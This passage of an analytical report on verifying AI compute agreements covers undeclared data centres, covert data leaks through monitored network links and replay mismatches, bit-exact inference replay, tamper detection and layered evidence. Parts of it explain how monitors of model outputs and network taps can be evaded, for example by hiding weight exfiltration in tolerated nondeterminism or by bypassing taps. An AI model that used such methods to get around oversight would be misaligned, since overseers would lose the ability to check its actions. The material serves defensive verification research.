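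Computers also give off unintended signals. In laboratory tests, researchers have used radio emissions to send data from isolated machines at about 1,000 bits a second over three metres, falling to about 100 over seven. Cankaya considers this risk negligible if the facility uses radio jamming and similar defences. But the lower rate equals Cankaya's estimate of what a cleaned network link would leak, so a verifier that worries about leaks through the link should also worry about radio emissions.

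No tap can detect a data centre that the prover never declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small such a facility must be for outside methods to miss it.

| Size, in H100 equivalents | Power | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
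| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100 equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. The evidence for that limit is thin, since it comes from one program for classifying satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. At the lower end of that range, a hidden cluster running at 40% of peak speed would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days.

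Sales records help account for chips that physical observation misses. Epoch AI, a research institute, could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run, which is another reason to track chips instead of searching for buildings. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

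### How much could leak through a watched link

Even if the verifier taps every cable, the prover might still hide information in traffic that looks normal. The Secure Gateway Device removes most of the choices that could carry a hidden message, but some remain.

Cankaya estimates how fast such a leak would have to be to matter. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might produce 10⁸ tokens a second, and Cankaya takes the secret extraction of 0.1% of that output as a somewhat arbitrary example of a serious violation. At 16 to 32 bits per token, this requires:

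10⁵ tokens × 16 to 32 bits = 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second.

Cankaya's rough estimate for a cleaned link is 100 bits a second, at least 16,000 times too slow. Nobody has tested that estimate. Cankaya had no data on the mix of traffic leaving a real AI data centre, calls the figures "informed guesses at best", and considers this the most important open question about relying on boundary taps alone.

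The answer also depends on how closely the verifier can reproduce the prover's computations. If rerunning a computation often gives slightly different results for innocent reasons, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a prover could use them to carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences could carry about 0.1 bits per token. They calculate that a prover controlling all the outputs of a 200,000-GPU cluster running at full capacity could leak up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. In the 100,000-GPU example, 0.1 bits per token gives 10 megabits a second, three to six times the rate needed.

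Even a leak of 100 bits a second could carry 270,000 to 540,000 tokens in a day, about the length of two to four novels. That is far too little to steal a large model or secretly serve many customers, but it could be enough to report the results of a weapons study or a research project. Cankaya and colleagues recognise this risk and propose accounting for the computing itself, because no gateway can reduce the leak to zero.

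### Why exact replay is hard

AI accelerators round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A GPU splits each long sum into pieces and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference may be enough for a replay to produce a different token from the original run.

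Even without cheating, a replayed response often differs from the original. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed 250 ordinary responses from each of four models. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of the tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of the responses contained at least one difference. If the example company's responses differed at the same rate, 3,200 checks of whole responses would produce about 1,300 to 2,800 mismatches without any cheating.

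A verifier could instead learn the normal rate of mismatches and look for an excess. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a monitor that does this while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below 1%. It quickly caught crude misuse of the outputs. But on one model, 250 responses were not enough for it to detect a more careful leak of about 0.03 bits per token. At 10⁸ tokens a second, that would be 3 megabits a second, about enough to extract 0.1% of the cluster's output. A longer record might reveal the leak, but exact replay would eliminate the normal mismatches that hide it.

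### How close replay can get

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this apparent randomness disappears if the prover keeps better records. With two widely used serving programs, repeated runs gave results that matched to the last bit when these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the model's weights and number format
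- the way the software divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Two different A100 cards gave the same results, and the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference. The exceptions came from a few pieces of software in which parts of the GPU add their results in an order that changes from run to run. Only the batch size normally changes while a model serves customers, so the prover would need to record one extra number per step.

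The verifier may not need the same GPUs as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The prover could therefore store one hash of a late intermediate result, such as the output of the model's last layer, and the verifier could recompute that hash to check nearly everything that came before.

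How much computation this imitation takes is disputed. Without any overhead from imitation, checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy about three server processors for a day. Cankaya estimates that imitation multiplies this by at least ten. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead of emulating an AI chip at around 10,000 times, which would mean about 30,000 processors. The expert may have meant imitating the whole chip, whereas Cankaya's program imitates only its arithmetic. A larger demonstration would help settle the question.

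Other researchers have changed the serving software so that the batch size no longer matters:

- *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text in the usual way, then recomputes the tokens in a fixed order before releasing them. If it finds a mismatch, it goes back and corrects the text.
- *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that keeps the same order of operations for each request, however the server groups or schedules its work. The system's designers used machine-checked proofs to show that such changes do not affect the results.

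Software that gives the same result for every batch size makes audits simpler, but an early version reduced the amount of text a server could produce by about 20%. DeepSeek reports much smaller losses for its V4 model. The software also removes some evidence, because with ordinary software the rounding errors can reveal that a GPU processed more requests than the prover declared.

Exact replay does not yet cover everything a treaty would need it to. Cankaya tested it only on NVIDIA GPUs, and only for inference, not training. Training software more often has the race conditions that make results vary, although developers can avoid them. The imitation program does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most frontier models. Cankaya expects that supporting them would require no new kind of arithmetic.

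### What the verifier still has to trust

Taps replace trust in the prover's chips with trust in a smaller set of devices and people. On the verifier's side, these include:

- **Receivers.** Turning fast pulses of light into bits requires a complex signal processor. The verifier needs one that the prover's state could not have altered.
- **Hash logic.** An error or a Trojan in this circuit could let false traffic through. The circuit is far simpler than an AI accelerator, but it still needs a trusted supply chain.
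- **Signing keys.** In one version of Cankaya's design, the taps sign their hashes. Their keys would then be in the prover's building, like the keys in its servers and network cards.
- **Guards, cameras, seals and inspectors.** They have to stop the prover from opening a tap, moving it or running a cable around it.

A tap that signs its records can have the same weakness as attested hardware. If the prover can work on the tap in private, it may be able to extract the signing key and sign a false record, as researchers did with Intel's processors. Taps are easier to protect than processors because there are fewer of them and the verifier chooses the chip. But unless somebody guards the tap, the party being inspected still has physical access to a device that holds a secret key.

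The prover also has to trust its guards to keep the verifier's inspectors from stealing data or planting devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover's staff accompany inspectors at all times, as the host's staff do in nuclear arms control. They also propose inspecting data centres during construction, since hidden rooms and cables are easier to find before the walls are finished.

### Detecting tampering with radio waves

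A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seals over many years and defeated them with simple tools, often within minutes. Researchers have therefore tried to detect the physical effects of an intrusion directly.

In 2022 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy placed antennas inside a working server. Radio waves bounce off everything in the metal case, so the received signal depends on what is inside and where it sits. The team pushed in needles at different points and reliably detected one 0.3 millimetres thick once its tip was a centimetre inside, but detected a 0.1-millimetre needle only in some positions. An attacker who opened the case to fit a memory interposer would change the signal much more, so this kind of sensor could protect both taps and attested servers.

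The following year, a team that included Glaser, one of the designers of the Apple IIe warhead monitor, applied the idea to a whole room. The researchers put 20 movable mirrors in a container with some barrels. Inspectors would first record the radio signal for many random mirror positions and keep the list secret. Later they would choose a position from the list, and equipment in the room would move the mirrors and return a new measurement. If somebody had moved a barrel by even a few millimetres, the measurement would differ from the record. The mirror position works like a nonce in attestation, because the host cannot prepare the answer in advance.

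Radio fingerprinting would suit a sealed tap enclosure, or a cluster that a treaty required its owner to shut down. It seems much less suitable for a working data centre, where technicians replace parts every day and each repair would change the fingerprint. The verifier would also have to trust the radio equipment and the people who made the first recording.

### Six layers of evidence

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend using several. They describe six "largely independent" layers and argue that each, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence about all four claims.

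| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work | The verifier may not trust the chip or its supplier |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between machines | Hard to install on the fastest links |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, together with repeated computations | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
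| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for other states to check |

The last three need little new technology and could start soonest. They also protect the technical layers, because a prover needs people to alter chips or bypass taps. Developers credited hundreds of people on the frontier models that Baker and colleagues examined, but the researchers warn that this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

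As with chips from several suppliers, the benefit of adding layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of violations. If their failures are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the prover has corrupted the guards, in which case both checks fail. To keep each check's total at 10%, each must also miss about 5.3% of violations when the guards are honest. The chance that both miss is then:

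0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

The second check has cut the risk by about half, not by nine-tenths.

Attested cards and taps do fail independently in some cases. A stolen NVIDIA key or a flaw in BlueField's firmware would defeat the cards but not a tap built from other chips. A faulty receiver in the tap would not affect the cards. Much of this independence would disappear if the taps used BlueField cards to compute their hashes.

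In other cases, the two fail together. A prover that controls the building can open a server and also run a cable around a tap, and the server's statement of custody may depend on the same guards who protect the tap. Both methods also record only the traffic that passes a particular point, so neither would find a second data centre. If the example company trains inside a copper-linked rack and sends out stored answers as cover, the card and the boundary tap will record the same innocent-looking traffic. If one method misses 10% of violations of this kind, the two together probably miss close to 10%.

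A verifier would therefore gain more by combining methods that miss different things. Workload certificates could cover computation inside the rack, power meters could show that the GPUs were busy at night, and staff could reveal why. Taps would guard against a vendor that issued false certificates.

More checks also cause more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly accuse an honest prover in 5% of inspections, at least one will do so in nearly 10%. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by first requesting an explanation. If the explanation fails, a focused investigation would follow, and then a temporary shutdown of the cluster.
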